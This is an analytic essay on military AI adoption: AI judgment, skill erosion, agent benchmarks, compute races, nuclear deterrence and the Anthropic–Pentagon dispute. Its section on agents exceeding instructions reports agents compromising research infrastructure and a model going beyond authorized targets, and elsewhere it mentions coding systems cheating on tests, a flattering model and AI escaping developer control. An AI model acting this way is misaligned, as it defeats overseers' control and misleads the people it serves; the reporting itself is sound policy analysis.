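Goldfarb and Lindsay's article appeared before the release of ChatGPT. Language models now write orders and compare plans, and AI agents may soon take over more staff work. At least one of the eight conditions is also outdated. It excludes tasks that need long chains of reasoning, background knowledge or common sense, but current models handle such tasks much better than the systems Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had in mind.

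War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. But a vendor had cleaned and organized the data first, and the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

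"Viable" meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so the organizers had specified much of what counted as a good plan before the software began. The result is strong evidence that machines can search for workable plans when people have prepared the problem, but weak evidence about judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because it did not measure whether the objective was worth the expected losses. Another essay in War on the Rocks warns that an orderly AI-written plan can hide the fact that nobody has made certain choices, such as which of two objectives comes first. It recommends giving commanders several competing framings of the problem instead of one finished solution.

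AI can still learn something about payoffs. A model with records of a commander's past decisions can estimate the L she would choose in a new case, which turns part of her judgment into a prediction. Developers can also train values into a model. Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches at West Point, suggests two approaches for military systems, according to Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟*. The Pentagon could give existing models operating instructions based on law and policy, or work with developers on a code of conduct for use in training.

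Language models may also expand the range of judgments that people can make in advance. An older targeting program needed L to be a number or a fixed rule. A language model can take written guidance on clinics, ceasefires and nervous allies and apply it to a case its writers didn't foresee. It may misread the guidance, as a lieutenant may. But Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a force can automate judgments it can specify in advance, so by their reasoning the set of judgments left to people can change.

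In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay still holds that judgment is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, and he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn." He had earlier classed generative AI as another form of statistical prediction. This defense risks becoming circular, because if people relabel every task that a model masters as prediction, no achievement by a model could count against the claim that judgment is human.

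A better reply is that payoffs in war are often not facts a model could discover. Suppose a president and a legislature disagree about how many civilian deaths to accept in order to destroy a launcher. A model could predict what each would say and propose a compromise, but the records contain no correct value of L. Someone with authority has to choose it and answer for the choice. Lipsky also thinks such decisions should stay with officers, because a model cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.

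This reply is convincing for the aims of a war and the limits on how to fight it, but less so for the many small decisions that follow. It also shifts from claiming that AI cannot make these judgments to claiming that governments should not let it, and a government that is losing a war may let it anyway. According to *The Machine Staff*, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among the country's officers. The essay argues that this is a poor choice because it makes Chinese headquarters easier to deceive. Even so, its evidence suggests that China may use AI to replace judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay would have the country develop.

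### The erosion of human skill

Officers can also give up judgment without anyone deciding that they should. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine and leave it decisions a person should make. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert imagines a commander looking at a screen full of possible targets, with aircraft minutes from running out of fuel. The AI highlights one building, and the commander still has to approve the strike but now considers only that building.

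The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that operators can, at least in principle, verify whether a vehicle-recognition model was right and retrain it if it was wrong. Language models that analyze intelligence or plan operations are harder to verify this way, and therefore harder to trust. A campaign plan may fail because the enemy was lucky, or succeed despite a bad assumption, so the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound.

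Repeated reliance on AI may weaken the skill needed for such checks. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia review research that links cognitive offloading (leaving mental effort to a tool) to weaker engagement and lower retention among learners. They also warn that people can mistake good short-term performance with AI for learning. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, raised a similar concern in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), telling Washington Technology that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way."

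Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, brought the issue to a wider policy audience with *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. The essay examines how the Pentagon's growing use of more capable AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgment. Training is where officers would normally gain the experience they need to challenge a machine.

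The evidence that AI erodes human judgment is still indirect. Augier and Porchia draw mainly on education and writing, and classroom results may not carry over to officers who practice under supervision for years. *The Machine Staff* warns that headquarters may lose the habit of planning without machines and be helpless when the network fails. The risk is plausible, but the Nellis trial was far too short to measure it.

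Human judgment is also a poor standard in some situations. TecnoAndroid's *IA militare, Probasco* relays Probasco's account of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In her account, the ship's automated system recommended not firing, but the crew believed the machine was wrong. She also thinks a person alone is too slow to defend a ship against an incoming missile. In such cases, keeping every decision in human hands could lead to deaths.

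The loss of skill would make judgment scarcer, but it need not slow a war. Suppose an officer accepts every recommendation to strike at 0.8, including the ones beside a clinic. He has in effect set L at 4 or less without considering how much harm a mistake there would do. The slow, contested war that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe depends on people who still stop to argue about that number. If officers no longer argue about it, AI could make decisions faster and worse, and the friction that might have restrained them would be gone.

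## The case that general-purpose AI agents could remove the bottlenecks

Unlike radios or electric motors, AI agents might help armed forces adopt the technology itself. Much of the work that delays a new system is cognitive: cleaning data, connecting old software, drafting contracts, completing security paperwork, planning tests and preparing courses. If agents can do most of this work, the decades that electrification took are a poor guide to how long armed forces will take to adopt AI.

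The most general version of this argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's expectation that advanced systems will solve their own deployment problems. In defense, people have mostly argued for parts of it. Teddy Collins, who worked at DeepMind before helping to write the Biden administration's 2024 security memorandum on AI, makes two of these narrower arguments in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025. He recalls defense officials who agreed that AI was a big deal but predicted only that it might speed up one well-defined process by 30 percent within 18 months. He thought they were missing how deep the changes could go. He also points out that the government used to build a separate system for each job, whereas a single current model can do many.

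Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks AI could bring changes as large as the shift from feudalism to a market economy, perhaps in less than a decade instead of two centuries. But he doesn't expect a superintelligence to remove every obstacle. He thinks the benefits will depend on how well the Pentagon absorbs each advance, so it has to build expertise and ties to the AI companies now.

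The Army has begun to act on a modest version of this idea. Its chief data and analytics officer, David Markowitz, described tools that let units build their own software in secure local workspaces without an "ivory tower" of experts, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*.

### One model in place of many tools

General models could save time even if no office worked any faster. Suppose ten offices each want a different analytic tool, and each tool needs nine months for a contract and security approval. If one approved model can serve all ten, the department goes through that process once, and every office can start when it ends. Pentagon staff now build agents this way on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models.

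Even with a shared general-purpose model, each office still has to supply its own data, test the model on its own task and train its own people. Security approval for summarizing mail should not also cover selecting targets. Collins also sees a new source of friction, because offices that guard their budgets have to pool them to pay for an expensive shared model. Danzig largely agrees but notes that the government mostly runs finished models, which takes much less computing power than training them.

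The first agent also has to get through the old process before it can speed up that process for anything else. Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defense official who opposes reorganizing the military around AI for now, writes in *The Case for Caution* that most of the department's information technology consists of 1970s-era mainframes and divided service networks. In *Agentic AI and the Pentagon's Integration Challenge* (Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2026), three founders of AI companies likewise treat the hard part as running agents on military networks and inside existing workflows. They sell help with that problem, but Markowitz, who doesn't, also said that ease of integration matters more to the Army's speed than having the best algorithm.

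An advocate of the agent argument can answer that connecting old software is a programming job, and programming is what agents do best. That answer works for technical obstacles such as an undocumented database, but not for rules that restrict where data can go. Colonel Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence command complained at the same event that policy requires separate networks for different classifications and partners. Even if an agent can translate between two data formats, it still needs permission to move the data.

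### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, and agents usually finish much sooner when they succeed.

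Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year fielding process, from one working week to about two working years. A program office that planned around today's agents would therefore underestimate what agents could do by the end of that process. This extrapolation is the best reason to doubt that past delays will recur.

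The pace could even increase if AI speeds up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic and found that AI might be doubling the rate of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

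An agent with a time horizon of one work week could not necessarily do a contracting officer's job for a week. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a program can check whether they were done correctly, and the people whose times set the scale were skilled but new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Before the November update added much longer tasks, it also called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes, both of which METR acknowledges. A military contract involves a dozen offices, and a mistake in it can give a losing bidder grounds for a protest.

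Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens any forecast that relies on the early part of the time-horizon curve. It doesn't imply a slowdown, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

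The weakest results are on tasks that require judgment. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. This matters for the argument that agents could remove the bottlenecks, because designing an evaluation is close to writing a test plan for a military system. Agents may be able to fill in the sections of a test plan long before they can be trusted to think of test cases like the plywood decoy.

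### How reliably they complete it

Success half the time is also a low standard for official work. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a measure does not address reliability at all. In METR's own data on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office that could identify in advance the tasks an agent always completes would gain a lot from even a mediocre one, but otherwise it would have to check all of the agent's work.

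Newer models are better but still inconsistent. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in mid-November, correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

Figures from inside AI companies are more useful here than benchmarks, because they describe real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour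 research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication tasks and 58 percent for analysis, against 43 percent for building research infrastructure. These results are mildly encouraging for using agents to write defense paperwork, but less so for using them to repair old military software.

Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the same kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents can handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives tasks more than thirty times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

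Naam's numbers make it unlikely that agents could run an acquisition office unattended today. They are weaker evidence against the claim that agents save time, because an agent that fails alone may still do most of a job if someone corrects it partway through. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so someone still has to know the work well enough to step in.

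### A 24-month example

How much time agents save depends on how much of the process they speed up. Suppose fielding a system takes T months, and agents complete the steps that take up a share s of that time k times faster. If the steps happen one after another, the process then takes T(1 − s + s/k) months.

If agents make 20 percent of a 24-month process ten times faster, the process still takes about 19.7 months. If they make 60 percent of it ten times faster, it takes about 11. Better agents add little after that, because the remaining steps would take 9.6 months even if the 60 percent took no time at all. People who expect agents to transform fielding and people who don't therefore disagree largely about what share of the process agents can speed up.

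Human checking also reduces the gain. Suppose an agent writes a ten-day security document in one day, but an engineer needs three more days to verify it. The work then takes four days, which is 2.5 times faster rather than ten times, and the 60 percent case takes 15.4 months instead of 11.

The share is easy to overestimate because the time a step takes includes waiting as well as work. A security file might take three weeks to write and then spend five months in a queue. An agent that writes the file in a day saves less than three weeks of that total. It could save more if its draft was good enough that reviewers didn't send it back, or if the reviewers had agents too. But speeding up a step that runs in parallel with a longer one may save no time. If the contract office finishes while the drone is still in flight trials, a faster contract doesn't bring the delivery date forward.

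At civilian software companies, AI has sped up coding more than the steps that follow it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The rest of the gain may have been lost in review, testing and decisions about what is worth shipping, which all come before a release. OpenAI's research may show a similar gap. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent runtime produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown.

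An armed force could have a worse version of this problem. If every unit can draft a requirement and a security file in an afternoon, the offices that approve them will receive many more of both. Unless those offices grow or change how they decide, their queues will get longer, and the 9.6 months in the example will become 12 or 15.

### What agents cannot do for an organization

Steckler's eight kinds of barrier each contain some information work, but in very different proportions.

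| Barrier | Work agents could speed up | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Labeling footage, debugging, shrinking models to fit a drone | Limits of chips, batteries and sensors |
| Cultural inertia | Very little | Careers, habits and trust |
| Bureaucratic processes | Drafting requirements, contracts and security files | Authority to sign and to accept risk |
| Political obstacles | Answering legislators' questions | Votes and local interests |
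| Industrial challenges | Production planning, finding suppliers | Factories, engines and workers |
| Testing requirements | Simulation, analysis of results | Ranges, mock enemies and flights |
| Integration | Connecting old software and data formats | Crowded airwaves, rules that separate networks |
| Human oversight | Preparing briefings and risk assessments | A person who decides and answers for it |

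Agents would help most with bureaucratic processes and integration. They would help with only some parts of technical problems and testing. The other four barriers are mainly matters of authority, trust, interests and factories, and extra cognitive labor does not change people's interests or supply the rest.

Agents might still weaken those barriers indirectly. A better replacement plan might have persuaded appropriators to let the Air Force retire the Global Hawk. A good simulation can show engineers which conditions are worth testing in an expensive flight, so they need fewer flights. A startup that can't get Caterpillar engines could use agents to redesign its ship around another supplier's. Quick prototypes may matter most, because a sergeant who can build a working tool in a week can show a skeptical colonel the tool instead of a briefing.

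The Army's experience with Shadow drones suggests that better reporting by agents may not be enough. Crews already knew that pairing the drones with Apache helicopters was failing, but the Army's culture rewarded good news. An agent could have found the same problem in the flight records, but one more accurate report would probably have changed little.

People who want to block a change can use agents as well. A service that dislikes a drone can produce objections, alternative studies and new requirements as easily as the drone's supporters can answer them. Legislators may ask for more reports once writing them takes little effort. Danzig gives a deeper reason to expect resistance to last. Startups replace companies that fail to change, but nobody creates ten rival navies and keeps the best one. He thinks change in the Pentagon requires determined civilian leaders working with open-minded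 officers, while Congress can slow change or speed it up but can't direct it. Agents could make such leaders more effective, but an organization without them would mostly do its old work faster. Jesus Caban, the Defense Health Agency's chief data officer, told the same audience as Markowitz that automating a "crappy process" doesn't fix it.

Plummer accepts that AI will speed up intelligence analysis, logistics forecasting and administration, but like Lindsay, he doubts that commercial success will carry over to combat. He therefore disagrees with the agent argument less than he appears to. He accepts much of the first column of the table but denies that it justifies new kinds of military units.

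### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need the fewest of the organizational changes that delay other systems. The agent works in the same medium as its target, and a small specialized unit can use a new tool without retraining brigades. A program can also check whether an attempt to break into a system succeeded. Newsroom America reports that training by trial and error has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers there too.

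Danzig uses the example of cyber to argue that the Pentagon should hurry. AI can automate both finding flaws in software and repairing them. Whichever turns out to be easier, he argues, the first side to automate this work gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. It can fix its own systems before anyone attacks them, and it can plant hidden access in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. A lead of a few months would matter far more in cyber than in a technology that takes fifteen years to spread through a fleet. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere in the armed forces is little reassurance about cyber.

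Some barriers would remain, though. Danzig complains that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each favor their own domain, and that no service exists to argue for cyber in budgets and promotions. Defense also involves more organizations than attack does. An agent may find a flaw in a logistics system overnight, but the office that owns the system has to approve and test the repair, and perhaps shut the system down while ships wait for parts. The old mainframes that Plummer describes will be among the hardest to fix. An attacker also needs legal authority and some confidence that the damage won't spread, but it has to find only one way in. Agents could therefore widen the gap between how fast a force can find its weaknesses and how fast it can fix them.

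### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. Help Net Security reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company also paused some training and further restricted its advanced models. OpenAI has more experience with these agents than any army and strong commercial reasons to keep them running, so its response is a fair indication of how a careful commander might react.

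Developers are trying to keep agents from exceeding their authorization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases when given a difficult or impossible task without the safeguards used in the public product. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI, which sells the model, designed and reported this single test, and an agent that behaves well in a known test may not do so on a military network with unfamiliar tools. But if independent testers found similar results across many tasks, one of the better reasons not to delegate to agents would weaken.

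Until then, a force that wants agents to do its paperwork has to decide what they may access or change. It can give an agent read-only access, log every action and require a person to approve each change. These precautions are sensible, but they lower k and add approvals to a process that already had too many. Agents also need supervision because they make ordinary errors. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's research agents report as finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

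Becker's proposed network reform involves the same trade-off. He argues that all the data should sit on one network, as he says banks manage to do. That would remove much of the integration work that slows military AI, but it would also let an agent that exceeded its instructions reach far more than it could on a separate network. Each new incident therefore strengthens the case for keeping the barriers that are hardest for agents to cross.

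## The case that the decisive competition runs through AI developers and compute

Some people who study advanced AI think a state could win its contest with a rival before most of its soldiers had used the AI system that decided it. The slowness of its armed forces would then matter much less. In this view, the lead that matters is held by the companies that train frontier models and by whoever owns the most compute, the chips and data centers that train and run those models. A large enough lead could give a state a decisive military capability that only a few specialists would need to operate.

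### From automated research to a wonder weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to learn to do the work of AI researchers. A developer could then run a vast number of copies in its data centers, and he thinks they might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in about a year. The resulting systems, which would be much more capable, would then design weapons. He compares the leader's advantage to that of the American-led coalition in 1991, which defeated Iraq's large but outdated army in a few weeks.

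In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also describe a loop in which AI improves AI, and they fear it could give one state a monopoly on power. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage before any project gets that far.

Jim Mitre of RAND, who with Colin Kahl counted at least five AI races, gave the Senate a more specific example in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asks what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. Such a model might produce a "wonder weapon," a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't launch one in return.

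A cyber weapon of this kind would bypass much of the friction that Steckler describes. But Mitre also told the senators, citing Horowitz's 2010 book, that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. A wonder weapon would therefore be an exception to the usual pattern, and the case for expecting one depends on several steps that could each fail.

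### Whether faster research feeds itself

AI already speeds up AI research at the leading companies, and METR thinks it might be doubling the rate of progress at Anthropic. But the doubling could be a one-time gain, and Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Suppose the first doubling of a model's research ability takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research s times faster, but the next one requires d times as much research because the easy improvements have already been made. Each doubling therefore takes d/s times as long as the one before. If s is 2 and d is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and in theory an unlimited number of them fit into four years. If s is only 1.2, they take 12 months, 15 months and then almost 19. AI still helps the researchers in that case, but progress slows.

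The value of s depends heavily on compute. Twice as many automated researchers can't do twice as much research if they share the same chips for their experiments. OpenAI's figures don't settle the question, because the company's computing power grew at the same time as its agents' activity. The best public evidence would be a series of ever-shorter doublings while the supply of chips stayed constant, but nobody has published that.

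A shortage of compute would weaken the prediction of runaway progress but strengthen the claim that data centers matter. If progress is limited by how many experiments developers can run, the developer with the most chips can run the most, and a rival can't make up the difference with talented researchers alone.

### The gap between leaders and followers

One developer's lead over another can stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it reaches the point at which AI doubles a developer's rate of progress. Over the next six months, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate, while the follower makes half a year's worth and reaches the same point. The leader's advantage has then grown from six to twelve months of old-rate progress. It stays at twelve because the follower now moves twice as fast too, and the follower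 still reaches each milestone six months after the leader.

In those six months, a state might break into a rival's networks and plant hidden access, but it could hardly design a new submarine, build fifty of them and train the crews.

Trailing developers have often caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. This is one older case, and it compares only public releases, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal research could be further ahead than outsiders can see.

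Followers can also catch up by stealing models. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cites RAND research that found frontier companies years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state attackers. Even if the United States keeps its lead, Brundage expects other states to be close behind, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running models. Aschenbrenner urged the laboratories to tighten their security because one successful theft could erase a lead that took years to build.

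A follower that steals the leader's software still needs chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower might have the equivalent of 100,000 elite programmers while the leader had a million. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and they depend on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, so the leader in compute has some ability to limit rivals' supply. A compute lead may therefore last longer than a model lead. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on the task. A hundred thousand automated programmers might be enough to find and repair the most important flaws in the follower's military networks, even if they could never launch as many attacks as the leader.

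### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so a decisive lead would have to work against a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection that AGI would not provide such a lead. In his view, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and better drones or faster economic growth in the United States wouldn't change that.

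To escape the threat of retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed an opponent's entire arsenal or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned. No one could test the whole operation beforehand, so even a brilliant AI system couldn't reliably estimate the chances of success.

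Destroying every weapon in a nuclear arsenal is difficult even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose the opponent has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent still leaves an 18 percent risk that at least one survives to hit a city.

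The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder. Fearon suggests adding decoys, disconnecting control systems from outside networks and choosing plans by coin flip, since AI can't predict a flip without information it lacks. A state facing excellent missile defenses could smuggle small devices into the enemy's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defenses. A colleague of Fearon's points out that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior.

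The calculation above is weakest where one fault could disable many weapons at once. Failures caused by a flaw in a command network would not be independent, and Mitre's million programmers would work on finding such flaws. Fearon answers that strict separation from outside networks would block most of these attacks, and that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. This is convincing for an arsenal whose owner has had time to prepare. It is less convincing for a small arsenal with old control systems, because Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that haven't changed. The changes states make in response, such as programming missiles in advance to fly without further orders, could also be dangerous.

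Fearon's argument also allows for a lead to matter a great deal below the nuclear level. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could protect its own networks while shutting down its opponent's might have a large conventional advantage for a while. He describes a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, rather than a wrestling match that the stronger side wins. A lead in AI models would help a state in a contest over territory for which its opponent wouldn't accept much risk of nuclear war.

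He also considers organizational friction. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and a thousand small policy decisions, then thousands more decisions before a military can use it. He therefore suspects that the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to the state that uses it to make its defense industry far more productive. That state would win by adopting AI widely, which would be consistent with Ding's work on diffusion.

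### Commercial rivalry and safety

Even if no lead is decisive, the race between developers can do harm before any army adopts their products. Brundage argues that AI is hard to make safe and that being first is profitable, so companies will cut corners on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

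His main evidence is how little time outsiders get to test new models. Companies typically report giving them a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier a company sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He doubts that more efficient testing fully explains the change, because companies would then fix more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on programming problems.

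These examples support his point about haste, but they are mild compared with the catastrophes he fears, and two faulty products aren't enough to establish how much of the haste came from competition. He has also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, yet OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

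Brundage describes several kinds of crisis that depend to very different degrees on military adoption of AI. In a "flash war," automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. This requires armed forces to have fielded such systems, so friction would reduce the risk. But a terrorist could use a commercial model to make a biological weapon, or an AI system could escape its developer's control during training, without any military adopting AI. Friction in the Pentagon provides no protection against those two dangers, and might indirectly worsen them if it slows defense agencies' preparations.

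Brundage doesn't expect friction to protect against the military dangers for long. He grants that procurement rules and caution may slow the use of AI in national security, but he thinks competition will make delay intolerable. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states can only guess at each other's progress, so fast and open development could be safer than slow and secret development. Her argument depends on openness, but commercial rivals and governments both have strong reasons to keep their best work secret. If they do, development would be rushed and states would still be guessing at each other's progress.

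### How much control states have

The decisive-lead argument tends to treat an American company's lead as the American government's. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why this is too simple. Governments want developers who are both skilled and compliant, but pursuing one goal tends to undermine the other. Strict rules drive away experts or slow them down, while looser rules let them refuse military work or sell to a rival.

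Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons since the 1990s and argue that it has changed with the pace of technology and the intensity of competition with other states.

| Period | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint projects with companies |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary rules and little oversight |
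| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building expertise inside government |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules and sanctions |

Each approach disappointed the people who chose it. In the second period, the Army relied heavily on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army had trouble overseeing the company and eventually canceled the program. In the third, the Navy set out to develop a combat drone, repeatedly changed the requirements and ended up with a drone for refueling other aircraft.

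The third row is the least convincing. Johansen and Kruck call technological change moderate in those years because the number of AI patents had leveled off. But in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the patent count didn't reflect this, the most important development of the period. The trade-off doesn't depend on that classification, and in 2026 the Pentagon faced it in dealing with one of the world's most capable developers.

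### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later.

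On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The armed forces had come to rely on them. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the negotiations collapsed.

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited an agency where Claude wouldn't help researchers with some questions,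 and a possible operation that Anthropic said would break its terms of use. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

The majority's reasoning applies to more than contract terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that standard, every commercial developer has some influence over what a military model will and won't do.

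On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

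Also on November 20, Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those are not the two uses that the court said the contract prohibited. According to Freedom Bunker, he said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities." If that is accurate, Claude is no longer used in Maven's targeting work.

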